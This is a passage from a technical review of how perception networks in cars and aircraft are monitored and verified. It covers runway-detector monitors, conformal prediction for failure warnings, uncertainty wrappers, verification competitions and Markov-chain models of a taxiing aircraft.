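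The data came from LARD, a public collection of landing images. Its 12,212 synthetic training images were meant for this task, but only 64% fell inside the ODD the team had defined. The team kept only those, with 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small network that suits onboard computers. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, and an image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box. A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true one was at least 0.7, a stricter threshold than the usual 0.5.

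The monitors were deliberately simple:

- The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside an approach cone, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and banked by no more than 10 degrees. It had no information about weather.
- The unfamiliarity monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training set.
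- The error monitor recorded boxes around the values in the network's last layer for correct detections, and rejected detections that fell outside them.

The team reported three measures, each as a share of all images: errors caught (safety gain), errors missed (residual hazard) and correct outputs rejected (availability cost). The detector was wrong on 20.2% of images. With all three monitors, the values were 0.097, 0.105 and 0.311. Converted into miss rates and false alarm rates, the main results are:

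| Monitors | Images rejected | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 21% | 77% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliarity | 19% | 80% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Error | 11% | 80% | 8% | 18.1% |
| ODD and error | 28% | 63% | 25% | 17.6% |
| All three | 41% | 52% | 39% | 17.7% |

The team emphasises that the monitors complement each other, since together they caught about half of the errors. But a monitor that rejected 41% of images at random would catch 41% of the errors. On these images, the ODD monitor and the unfamiliarity monitor did hardly better than chance, and only the error monitor clearly did. Adding the unfamiliarity monitor to the other two discarded another 13% of the images and left the accepted ones no more reliable. (The comparison is a little harsh on the ODD monitor, which is supposed to reject an approach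 outside the cone even when the detector copes with it.)

In a second experiment, the team corrupted the test images in five ways at three strengths. The ODD monitor could not notice this, because the aircraft's position hadn't changed. A selection of the results shows how differently the other two behaved:

| Corruption | Images with errors | Unfamiliarity monitor: miss / false alarm rate | Error monitor: miss / false alarm rate |
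|---|---|---|---|
| Strong brightness | 61% | 0% / 100% | 66% / 25% |
| Strong fog | 29% | 4% / 94% | 73% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 85% / 22% | 84% / 18% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 0% / 100% | 94% / 46% |

The unfamiliarity monitor caught every error under strong brightness and noise by rejecting every image. Rejecting everything is sensible when four out of five outputs are wrong. But in strong fog the detector was still right 71% of the time, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those correct outputs too. Frosted blur leaves brightness and the other three properties much closer to normal, and the monitor missed most of the errors the blur caused.

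Under strong noise, the error monitor was more likely to reject a correct output than a wrong one. This is probably because it examines the values behind each predicted box, so it has nothing to examine when noise hides the runway and the detector draws no box. SMIRK's monitor had the same limitation.

The team recommends filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first and leaving less clear cases to the error monitor. They accept that many corrupted images will be rejected because they expect such images to be rare. That may be true of sensor noise, but it is doubtful for fog at many airports. They also conclude that the monitors reject too many good outputs for safety-critical use. Better monitors would improve these figures, but the experiment is still useful because it counts false alarms and missed errors on the same images.

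### What the usual tests leave out

Many monitors have never been tested that way. According to Ferreira and colleagues, researchers typically create "novel" inputs by merging two image collections with no shared categories or by withholding some categories during training. To simulate changed conditions, they usually add artificial noise, blur or fog. Neither method covers what the review calls semantic shift, where a known object looks or behaves unusually, such as an overturned lorry, or a pedestrian in winter clothes when the training images were taken in summer. Denoising the image or switching to a backup camera won't help in these cases.

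Tests on stored images can also make a system look safer than it is. Haq and colleagues found safety violations in simulation that tests on individual images had not revealed. Simulation also allows a direct comparison of a system with and without its monitor. Cofer and colleagues combined four monitors for an aircraft that taxis by camera, and in their experimental data the monitors prevented every case in which the network would have steered the aircraft off the runway. Nobody knows how well such results hold outside the simulator, where unexpected conditions arise.

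In real traffic, engineers have to record the sensor data and label it afterwards, and Ferreira and colleagues recommend repeating this periodically because conditions change. Engineers can use the frames that triggered a warning for retraining and to count false warnings. They also have to label some frames without a warning, because only those can contain misses.

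## Warnings with a statistical guarantee

Engineers can use labelled recordings of failures both to test a monitor and to set its threshold. A raw score, such as a reconstruction error or a distance from the training data, has no natural boundary between acceptable and dangerous values. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a boundary so that the probability of an error stays below a stated limit. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. Even these minimal assumptions are hard to meet on public roads.

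### How ranking produces a bound

In its standard form, the method puts a range around a prediction. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a pedestrian, and an engineer wants a range that contains the true distance 95% of the time. In the "split" version of the method, she does the following:

1. She sets aside 99 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. She runs the network on them and records how many metres each estimate is off.
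3. She sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. She picks the 95th, which might be 1.8 metres.
5. In operation, the system reports its estimate plus or minus 1.8 metres.

With n held-out examples and a tolerated error rate α, she picks the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.95 = 95.

This method assumes that the next image and the 99 with known errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 100 could have arrived is equally likely. The error on the next image is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 95% probability of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the true distance lies within 1.8 metres of the estimate. This holds regardless of how the network works or how its errors are distributed, though a poor network gets a wider range.

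### Calibrating a warning on failures only

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning to warnings in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. Their driver-alert system predicts how nearby road users will move and computes a safety score, essentially the predicted distance to the nearest one. It should warn whenever the true distance is about to fall below a limit. The prediction may be wrong, so the system can't simply compare the predicted distance with that limit.

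Instead, they collect situations that turned out to be unsafe and look at the scores the system had given them. With n such failures, the most cautious useful rule is to warn whenever a new score is no higher than the highest of the n. This rule misses the next failure only if its score is higher than all the others, which has probability 1/(n + 1) if the failures are exchangeable. Four failures give a miss rate of 20%, 99 give 1%, and 999 give 0.1%. Luo and colleagues prove a slightly looser bound, so their condition requires more than 999 failures for a 0.1% miss rate. An engineer who can tolerate more misses can use the k-th highest score as the threshold, which gives a miss rate of k/(n + 1) and fewer false alarms.

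Guaranteeing a low miss rate without frequent false alarms requires enough examples of failures. Luo and colleagues prove that a rule based only on the ranking of scores, with n failures and a target miss rate of ε, has a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)ε. With 99 failures and a target miss rate of 0.1%, such a rule therefore raises false alarms in at least 90% of safe situations.

The tests of the method used recorded drives from Boston and Singapore. Because situations within one drive resemble each other, the tests included a single trajectory from each 20-second scene, which left only 50 to 70 unsafe situations for calibration. Over 100 random divisions of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the bound, and the average false alarm rate was well below 1%.

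The failures in this test were dangerous traffic situations, not perception errors. The same steps would work for overlooked pedestrians if the monitor scored the whole image, because an overlooked pedestrian has no box to score.

In a second test, the system had to warn that a robot gripper would fail to pick up an object. With a miss rate of 5%, the false alarm rate was 11%, and allowing 10% misses reduced it to 4%. The guarantee holds even for a worthless score. When Luo and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the bound, but the system raised false alarms in 90% to 95% of safe cases.

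### The approved monitor may be worse than average

The figure of 1/(n + 1) is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected. A manufacturer collects one set and uses the resulting threshold in every car. If the 99 failures happen to include none with a deceptively high safety score, that threshold is too low. If the failures are independent, the probability that the monitor's true miss rate exceeds t is (1 − t)ⁿ. With 99 failures, the true miss rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 1% and about a 5% chance of exceeding 3%.

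Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose a guarantee for a single calibrated predictor, which is what a certifier approves. For a monitor that uses the highest failure score as its threshold, the formula above gives the price of such a guarantee:

| Target miss rate | Failures needed on average | Failures needed for 95% confidence in one monitor |
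|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

A conventional test also requires the number of failures in the last column, so the average guarantee needs about a third as many. Luo and colleagues suggest a much larger reduction because they compare their method with a general inequality that would require about 600 failures for a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence. But that inequality also has to cover thresholds that miss some of the recorded failures.

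Their results show how much the miss rate can vary between individual monitors. On a driving dataset from Lyft, with a target miss rate of 4%, the variance across the 100 divisions was 0.0019. They consider this very low, but it corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, more than the target. Small test sets probably explain part of the spread.

### When the next failure is not like the others

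Exchangeability fails when the car meets conditions that the calibration set doesn't represent. For example, engineers can't use failures recorded in summer to predict the scores of failures in snow. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on uncertainty in neural networks, warns that conformal methods may lose their coverage under distribution shift unless engineers extend them. A software update causes the same problem, because a new version of the detector eliminates some failures and introduces others.

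Luo and colleagues reply that engineers can recalibrate, since their method needs only about 50 unsafe examples. That is reasonable if the target miss rate is a few per cent. To guarantee a miss rate of one in a thousand, a developer whose detector fails on one image in a thousand would need about a million independent images for every new release.

An easier remedy, which Tibshirani and colleagues worked out in 2019, is to weight the recorded failures. Suppose 10 of 100 recorded failures happened at dusk, but in winter 40% of failures will. The engineer gives each dusk failure a weight of four and each of the others a weight of two-thirds, then sets the threshold on the weighted scores. By a common rule of thumb, the 100 weighted failures give only about as much information as 50 equally weighted ones. She also has to know how the mix of conditions has changed, and weighting can't help with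 snow if the calibration set contains none.

Gibbs and Candès developed a method that adjusts the threshold during operation without knowing what has changed. After each failure, the system updates the miss rate it is aiming for:

α_new = α_old + γ(α − m),

where α is the target, γ is a small step size, and m is 1 if the monitor missed the failure and 0 if it caught it. A miss lowers the value and makes the monitor more cautious. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches the target however conditions change. But the monitor may still miss many failures at the start of the first snowstorm, and the system must somehow learn of each miss, which a car that has overlooked a pedestrian usually won't. A threshold that changes in service may also conflict with EASA's intention not to let certified systems keep learning.

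Successive video frames are not independent. In operation, each frame on its own can still be exchangeable with the calibration set, so the bound holds for each frame, but the bound doesn't prevent misses from occurring together. If the monitor misses a failure in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next.

Luo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters to individual drivers, most of whom will face at most one collision. They concede that it matters to a company with a large fleet, where many monitors could fail at the same time. A certifier has the same problem as the company, because she approves a type of car rather than individual cars. For example, low sun on one evening could make the same monitor fail in thousands of cars.

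### Guarantees for fog, for children and for a single image

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only to the average miss rate, so, like average calibration, it can hide poor performance in a particular condition. If a tenth of all failures happen in fog, a monitor that misses 41% of those and 1% of the rest still has an overall miss rate of 5%.

Group-wise calibration, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction, addresses this by giving each group its own threshold, so each group needs its own failures. A miss rate of one in a thousand in each of 60 combinations of weather, distance and light requires 999 failures per combination, or about 60,000 in total. Failures in the rarer groups may be very hard to find. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* (2018) notes that data with the most important quality problems may be sparse in a representative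 sample and difficult to collect.

The system can measure fog, but it can't identify an overlooked pedestrian as a child. It can still protect children as a group by using the most cautious of all the groups' thresholds everywhere. The guarantee then holds for every listed group, but adults and empty roads will set off more false alarms.

No useful guarantee can hold for each individual image without further assumptions, though a certifier might prefer one. The engineers' data cannot rule out that the detector fails on an image that differs from all those they have recorded. A monitor that must catch at least 99% of failures on every possible image, whatever the world is like, therefore has to warn about such an image at least 99% of the time. Practically every new image differs from the recorded ones, so the monitor would warn almost constantly.

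Barber, Candès and colleagues showed in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021) that it doesn't help much to limit the guarantee to groups above a minimum size. Suppose it must hold in every conceivable group that makes up at least 5% of cases. The crude way to achieve a 1% error rate in all of them is to lower the overall error rate to 0.05 × 1% = 0.05%, and they proved that, in general, no method does substantially better. For a failure warning, this requires 1,999 failures and increases false alarms. Guarantees for a short list of named groups remain feasible, so an assessor has to decide which groups belong on the list.

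### The uncertainty wrapper

The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany has built a method around such a list, except that an algorithm draws it up. Kläs and Sembach introduced the "uncertainty wrapper" in 2019. It treats the perception network as a closed box and estimates from outside how likely the output is to be wrong. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how engineers build one:

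1. They list factors that could degrade the input, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and find a way to measure each, for example with a rain sensor.
2. They train a decision tree on these factors and on whether the network was right. The tree asks a series of simple questions, such as whether the pedestrian is more than 15 metres away, and so sorts situations into groups with similar error rates.
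3. They run fresh, representative data through the tree and count the errors in each group.
4. From each count they calculate an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen level of confidence.
5. A separate check estimates whether the system is outside its intended scope, for example because the car has left Germany.

The size of a group limits how low its bound can be. If the network makes no errors on 200 independent samples, the standard binomial formula gives an upper bound of 3.4% on the error rate at 99.9% confidence, since 0.966²⁰⁰ is about 0.001. A bound of 0.1% would take about 6,900 error-free samples.

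An assessor can read the tree and dispute it, which is hardly possible with the spread of an ensemble. But the tree's estimates jump at the boundaries, so a pedestrian at 14.9 metres may get a very different error rate from one at 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on simulated pedestrian scenes. All five reduced the jumps but took longer to compute and were harder to interpret.

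*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extends the wrapper to sequences of images, using German traffic signs. As the car approaches a sign, the system classifies each image and takes a majority vote over the classifications so far. The vote reduced the error rate from 7.89% to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image.

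The team also tried estimating the vote's uncertainty by multiplying the uncertainties of the individual images, as if their errors were independent. The resulting estimates were far too low, because the same rain or dirt affects every image in a sequence. The extended wrapper instead gives its tree information about the sequence, such as the share of earlier classifications that agree with the current vote. In 65.9% of cases, it could put the error rate below 0.72% with 99.9% confidence.

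This bounds how often an accepted output is wrong, and one can estimate the miss rate from it. Suppose the car accepts only those 65.9% of cases and treats the rest as warnings. Wrong outputs without a warning then make up at most 0.659 × 0.72% = 0.47% of all cases. Since 5.57% of all votes are wrong, the miss rate is at most about 8.5%. The false alarm rate is about 30%, because most of the rejected votes are correct.

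These figures are probably optimistic. The weather effects were artificial, and all the data lay within the intended scope. The team built the calibration set from 392 recorded approaches, using each one 28 times with different simulated conditions. Counting the resulting images as independent samples would make the bounds too low.

Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, found that the wrapper gave more reliable error rates for single outputs than conformal prediction, which was not designed for that task. For sets of possible answers, a combination of the two methods adapted best to different conditions.

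### A runway check borrowed from satellite navigation

Conformal prediction and the wrapper both derive their bounds from recorded examples. In the runway-landing study by Valentin and colleagues, the bound comes from an assumed error distribution and from geometry. The study checks the predicted corners against the runway's known shape, adapting a satellite navigation method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). In RAIM, a receiver measures its distance to more satellites than it needs, so a faulty measurement conflicts with the rest. The study uses the four runway corners in place of the satellites.

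The network predicts one σ for each corner's horizontal coordinate in the image and another for its vertical coordinate. When the system fits an aircraft position and orientation to these eight coordinates, it gives less weight to those with a large σ. It then divides the remaining gap between each predicted coordinate and its fitted value by that coordinate's σ, squares the results and adds them up, after a correction for the fitting. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the system rejects all the corners.

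Position and orientation consist of six numbers, so eight measurements leave two to spare. If the errors follow the predicted bell curves, the sum has a known distribution (chi-squared with two degrees of freedom), and the probability that it exceeds t is e^(−t/2). A threshold of 13.8, for example, would give a false alarm rate of 0.1%. (The published pseudocode reverses the final comparison, but the text leaves no doubt about the intended rule.)

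The data came from LARD, with 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation. The team cropped each image around the runway, so the network did not have to find it. The design computes each corner as a weighted average over a coarse map of the image. With three standard networks, it had an average error of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 for a conventional output layer. All the models ran at 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop.

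The predicted σ was typically about one pixel and slightly too small. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing it by about 20% for safety-critical use. If every σ is too small by a factor of 1.2, the sum comes out 1.44 times too large, and the false alarm rate at a threshold of 13.8 rises from 0.1% to 0.8%. Valentin and colleagues consider it safer to overestimate σ than to underestimate it, but they acknowledge that overestimating it makes the check less sensitive and lets more faulty predictions through.

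To test whether the check detects faults, they started from a real mistake in which the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. They shifted the corners by the same distance in all the validation images and recalculated the sums. In their plot, the faulty cases are clearly separate from the normal ones, but they report no miss rate, and a fault this large is very easy to detect.

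Their analysis also identifies a fault that the check can't detect. If all the corners are wrong in a consistent way, some aircraft position fits them perfectly. For example, a network that locked on to a parallel runway of the same size would produce four corners that agree closely. Errors that affect every measurement are much more likely here than with satellites, which mostly fail one at a time, because a single network derives all four corners from a single image.

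The chi-squared calculation therefore bounds false alarms only if the bell curves are accurate, and it doesn't bound misses. To bound misses, a developer could collect landings in which the computed position was dangerously wrong, rank their sums and set the threshold from that ranking, as Luo and colleagues did with unsafe traffic situations.

### One calibration for many rules

A monitor may also have to check rules that extend over time, such as "the gap ahead has stayed above the limit for the last four steps". Operators change such rules from one mission to the next, and calibrating a new monitor for each would take a lot of work. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs only one calibration for a whole family of rules.

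The network uses images to predict a fixed set of building blocks, each a safety margin over a certain period. A positive margin means that the condition held. Conformal calibration then finds a correction large enough to cover the worst overestimate among all the blocks at least 90% of the time, and the monitor subtracts it from every margin. If all the corrected margins are lower than the true ones, the monitor can safely evaluate any rule that joins blocks with "and" or "or", because "and" takes the smallest margin and "or" takes the largest.

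Suppose the network predicts margins of 3.0 ahead and 1.2 to the left, and the correction is 0.8. The corrected margins are 2.2 and 0.4, so the monitor certifies the rule "clear ahead and to the left". With a correction of 1.5, the second margin would be −0.3, and the monitor would report the situation as uncertain.

Hoxha and colleagues tested this on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 1,066 traffic scenes for calibration and 567 for testing. The images were simplified views from above, drawn from the recorded positions of the vehicles, so the test left out most of what makes camera perception difficult. The monitor met its guarantee of at least 90% for every rule.

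A monitor can meet that guarantee and still miss many unsafe steps. In the detailed results, one safety condition held in 96% of time steps. The monitor certified 85.0% of all steps as safe, and 98.5% of those certificates were correct, but it also certified 31.9% of the unsafe steps. Because unsafe steps were so rare, these errors amounted to only 1.3% of all steps, well within the 10% allowed. A monitor that certified every step would also have met the limit, since it would have been wrong only 4% of the time. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating only on failures.

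The paper also includes a stricter version, in which the bound must hold throughout at least 90% of scenes. In the tests, this version certified no unsafe steps, but the share of steps it certified for the same condition fell from 85.0% to 52.0%. For a rule that combined three safety conditions and held 34% of the time, the share certified rounded to zero.

In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) instead build caution into a model of the system. In their example, an aircraft approaches a runway with vehicles on the ground, and the monitor can't directly observe their true positions. The researchers learn from simulation runs how likely the situation is to change from one state to another, and record each probability as a range. The monitor then reports the highest risk compatible with these ranges and its observations. If the true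 probabilities lie within the ranges, its estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor with the same observations.

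## Formal verification and where it depends on confidence estimates

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system meets a precisely stated property for every input in a stated set, whereas a statistical guarantee allows a stated share of errors. For a perception network, the hard part is finding a property that is both provable and worth proving. Researchers usually choose stability, which means that small changes to an image must not change the output.

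### What a robustness proof shows

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, give the standard definition. A network f is locally robust at an image x if

∀x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

Here x′ is any other image, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between x and x′, and ε is the largest distance allowed. The class is the label with the highest score. For images, distance usually means the largest change in any single pixel value. If ε is 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, each pixel value may rise or fall by up to two levels, independently of the others. A colour image of only 52 × 52 pixels has 8,112 values, so there are 5⁸¹¹² possible variants, too many to test one by one.

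A verifier covers them all at once by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. A toy network with two pixels shows how:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.25

ReLU replaces a negative number with zero and leaves other numbers alone. The output y is the pedestrian score minus the background score, so the network reports a pedestrian when y is positive. For the image (2, 1), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and y is 2.25. Now let each pixel change by up to 1, so that x₁ lies between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 2. Interval propagation goes through the network layer by layer:

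1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 5, and so does h₁.
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 3. ReLU cuts off the negative part, so h₂ lies between 0 and 3.
3. The lowest possible y is the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂, plus 0.25, which is −1.75. The highest is 5.25.

The range includes negative numbers, so this calculation proves nothing. It doesn't give a counterexample either, because it combines h₁ = 1, which requires x₁ = 1, with h₂ = 3, which requires x₁ = 3, and no image can satisfy both.

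Better verifiers carry formulas through the network as well as ranges. When x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 3, h₂ never exceeds the straight line 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 1). Replacing h₂ with that line gives y ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.5, which is never lower than −0.25. This lower bound is much closer to being positive, but it is still negative.

The remaining slack comes from the bend in the second ReLU, so the verifier splits the problem there:

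- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂ + 0.25, which is at least 0.25.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = h₁ + 0.25, which is at least 1.25.

Both cases are positive, so the network is robust at this image for ε = 1.

Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of cases, so thirty of them give more than a billion. Branch and bound reduces the number the solver has to check. The solver computes bounds for a case, discards the case if the bounds prove the property there, and splits it further if they don't. It also searches for an image that violates the property. The run ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

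### What the tools can handle

Researchers compare these solvers every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen tools and 24 main test sets. The year before, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had counted eight teams and 16 main test sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Some of its results were:

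| Test set | Network and input | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 300 neurons, 5 numbers | All 186 solved |
| Object detector, a reduced YOLOv2 | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | 66 of 72 proved |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters, 150,528 input values | 18 of 18 proved |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 parameters, 3,072 input values | 123 of 200 proved |
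| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, up to 64 × 64 pixels | None proved, 36 of 45 refuted |

Some of the 18 VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel change, which leaves few uncertain ReLUs to split, so the VGG-16 result doesn't show that network size is no longer a problem. The best of the traffic-sign classifiers recognised 96% of German test signs, yet no tool proved any of the classifiers stable for any tested image, even when pixel values could change by just one unit.

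Even SMIRK's simulator-only detector has about 7.5 million parameters. An ordinary car camera image of 1280 × 960 pixels has about 450 times as many pixels as the images in the object-detector test. Bansal and colleagues conclude that network verification doesn't scale to the networks in current autonomous vehicles, and the 2026 results give little reason to disagree. The competition's largest input, with 1.2 million values, came from the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace. Four tools found counterexamples to all six of its properties. Verifiers can evidently find faults in much larger networks than those in which they can rule faults out, so they may still be useful to developers of large networks.

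Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes the network less accurate. One test set in the competition used networks trained this way on small photographs in ten categories. For a permitted change of up to 2/255 per pixel value, one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier proved that 66.0% were both classified correctly and stable, meaning that no permitted change would alter the classification. For 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. That network misclassified more than 40% of the images, an error rate no certifier would accept in a detector, even one that was easier to verify.

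The verifier is also software and can be wrong. On a test set with deliberately hidden counterexamples, even the winner gave one incorrect answer. A tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 transformer properties, compared with the winner's 123. The organisers can't easily check ACT's claims, because the designers of that test set had removed most of the images with known counterexamples. On other sets, ten of ACT's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

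"Proved" does not mean the same thing for every entrant in the competition. SobolBox reports that a property holds when extensive sampling finds no violation, which its developer acknowledges is not a sound proof. For large networks, NNV can fall back on conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the chip in the car rounds every result. An assessor should therefore ask for a proof that a second, simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

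### Stable and wrong

The two-pixel calculation did not depend on what the image showed. If (2, 1) is a picture of a litter bin, the network wrongly reports a pedestrian, and the proof shows that it will make the same mistake for every nearby image. Likewise, if a detector misses the woman by the hedge, a robustness proof at that image shows that it also misses her when the brightness is slightly different.

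Testers can avoid the most obvious form of this problem by attempting proofs only for images that they have labelled and the network gets right. Each proof then covers a small region around the tested image, which rarely includes other scenes that a driver would call similar. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 40 and the road behind it 120. If the pedestrian moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along the edge of the coat change by 80. A proof for changes of up to 2 no longer applies, although the scene is almost the same.

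One competition test set describes changes as camera movements, which is closer to what happens on a road. The winner proved 93 of the test set's 100 properties. But the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres along one axis, which a car at 70 km/h covers in about half a microsecond.

This gap between the property engineers can prove and the one they need is the specification problem. The problem largely does not arise for the collision-avoidance networks, because their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft and an engineer can write down which advice is acceptable in each situation. A camera network has no input called "distance to the pedestrian", and Valentin adds that it has no such variable inside either. A conventional program would store the runway's position under a name that a proof could refer to, whereas a network spreads it over many unlabelled intermediate values.

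Calibration has the opposite strengths. It compares scores with the truth, but only as frequencies over a distribution of inputs. Robustness covers every input in a region, but involves neither the truth nor probabilities. A network can have either property without the other:

- A detector reports "pedestrian, 0.99" for every image. It is robust for any ε. If half the images contain no pedestrian, its score is too high by 0.49.
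- A detector that always gives a score of 0.90 and is right 90% of the time stays calibrated even if an attacker could reverse any of its answers with a faint pattern. Such patterns practically never occur by chance, so they don't affect the frequencies.

Each of the three approaches below combines a proof with measurements of behaviour, and those measurements limit how much assurance the proof provides.

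### Proving stability only above a confidence threshold

Local robustness is defined only around chosen images. A certifier would prefer a statement about every input, but if the definition were extended to all pairs of inputs, only a network that gives every input the same label would pass. Any other network has a boundary between two labels, and inputs on opposite sides of that boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

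Athavale and colleagues therefore exempt inputs with low confidence. Their property is

∀x, x′: x and x′ are close, and conf(f(x)) > κ → class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)),

where conf is the highest softmax score and κ is a threshold. The network may change its answer near a boundary, provided its confidence there is low. If κ is 0.9, no input with a score above 0.9 may have a close neighbour with a different label.

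The property concerns two inputs at once, so the method joins two copies of the network and uses a solver to search for a pair that violates it. The solver can't handle softmax directly, so Athavale and colleagues replace it with an approximation built from 35 straight segments. According to their theorem, the approximation's error in confidence is at most 0.01 for two classes, but the bound rises to 0.51 for ten. To establish the property above a given confidence threshold with ten classes, the proof for the approximate network would have to use a threshold about 0.5 lower, which is a serious obstacle for detectors with many classes.

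The experiments used tables of personal data, not images, and networks with at most 50 neurons. For a network that rates credit risks, the solver found violations at thresholds below 0.7 and proved the property above 0.75. For three other networks, it proved the property for all thresholds above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less. One of these three predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and its predictions are provably stable even though only 74% of them are correct.

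The proofs that start at 0.5 need some caution. With two classes, the score passes through 0.5 wherever the answer changes, so inputs just either side of the boundary have different answers, both with scores slightly above 0.5. A two-class network can therefore meet the property from 0.5 upwards only if its answer hardly depends on the numerical inputs. Such a network is close to the single-label network that the definition was meant to rule out.

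When the solver could alter a defendant's recorded ethnicity, it found cases where the answer changed even though the confidence score was above 0.99. At a threshold of 0.999, it took nearly three hours to prove that there were no such cases.

For perception, a proof of this kind would rest on the assumption that high scores indicate correct answers in the conditions where the car drives. Suppose a car acts only on scores above 0.9, that 80% of images reach this threshold, and that 1% of the accepted outputs are wrong in daylight. The car then acts on a wrong output for 0.8% of all images. If the scores stay as high at dusk but 10% of the accepted outputs are wrong, the share rises to 8%. The theorem remains true because the network hasn't changed, but the car now acts on ten times as many stable errors.

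### Measured error rates in a model of the control loop

A second approach replaces the network in the proof with its error rates. The best-known example uses TaxiNet, an experimental network that estimates from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway and how far its heading is off. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Calinescu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They divided position and heading into a few bands and counted, on a representative set of images, how often the network reported each band when the aircraft was in another.

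These counts go into a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. A probabilistic model checker then solves the chain's equations to find, for example, the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway. A simplified chain with invented numbers shows the calculation:

| Aircraft's position | Chance of a wrong estimate | Next position if right | Next position if wrong |
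|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1% | Centre | Side |
| Side | 2% | Centre | Edge |
| Edge | 10% | Side | Off the taxiway |

The property to check is that an aircraft starting in the centre stays on the taxiway for 100 steps. The chance that it doesn't is about 0.2%. Accuracy figures for the network don't provide this probability, which also reflects how the controller corrects most errors before they matter. The aircraft leaves the taxiway only when wrong estimates outnumber corrections by three, so if rain doubles every error rate, the probability rises about eightfold, to 1.6%.

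The result is exact for the chain, but the chain may not match how the aircraft behaves. It relies on two assumptions that come from the data. The first is that the error rates are right. The rates that matter most are often the least certain, because few images are recorded with the aircraft near the taxiway's edge. If the 10% error rate comes from 4 errors in 40 images, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 24%, and the chance of leaving the taxiway between 0.06% and 0.5%. An analyst can enter such a range instead of a single number and report the worst case, much as Skurka and colleagues did for their runway monitor.

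The other assumption is that errors depend only on the aircraft's position. Glare violates this assumption because an error caused by glare is likely to recur in the next image. If every wrong estimate had a 50% chance of being followed immediately by another, the probability of leaving the taxiway within 100 steps would be about 21%, a hundred times the original result. A more detailed model can include glare as a separate state, but only if somebody has thought of it and measured the error rates with and without it.

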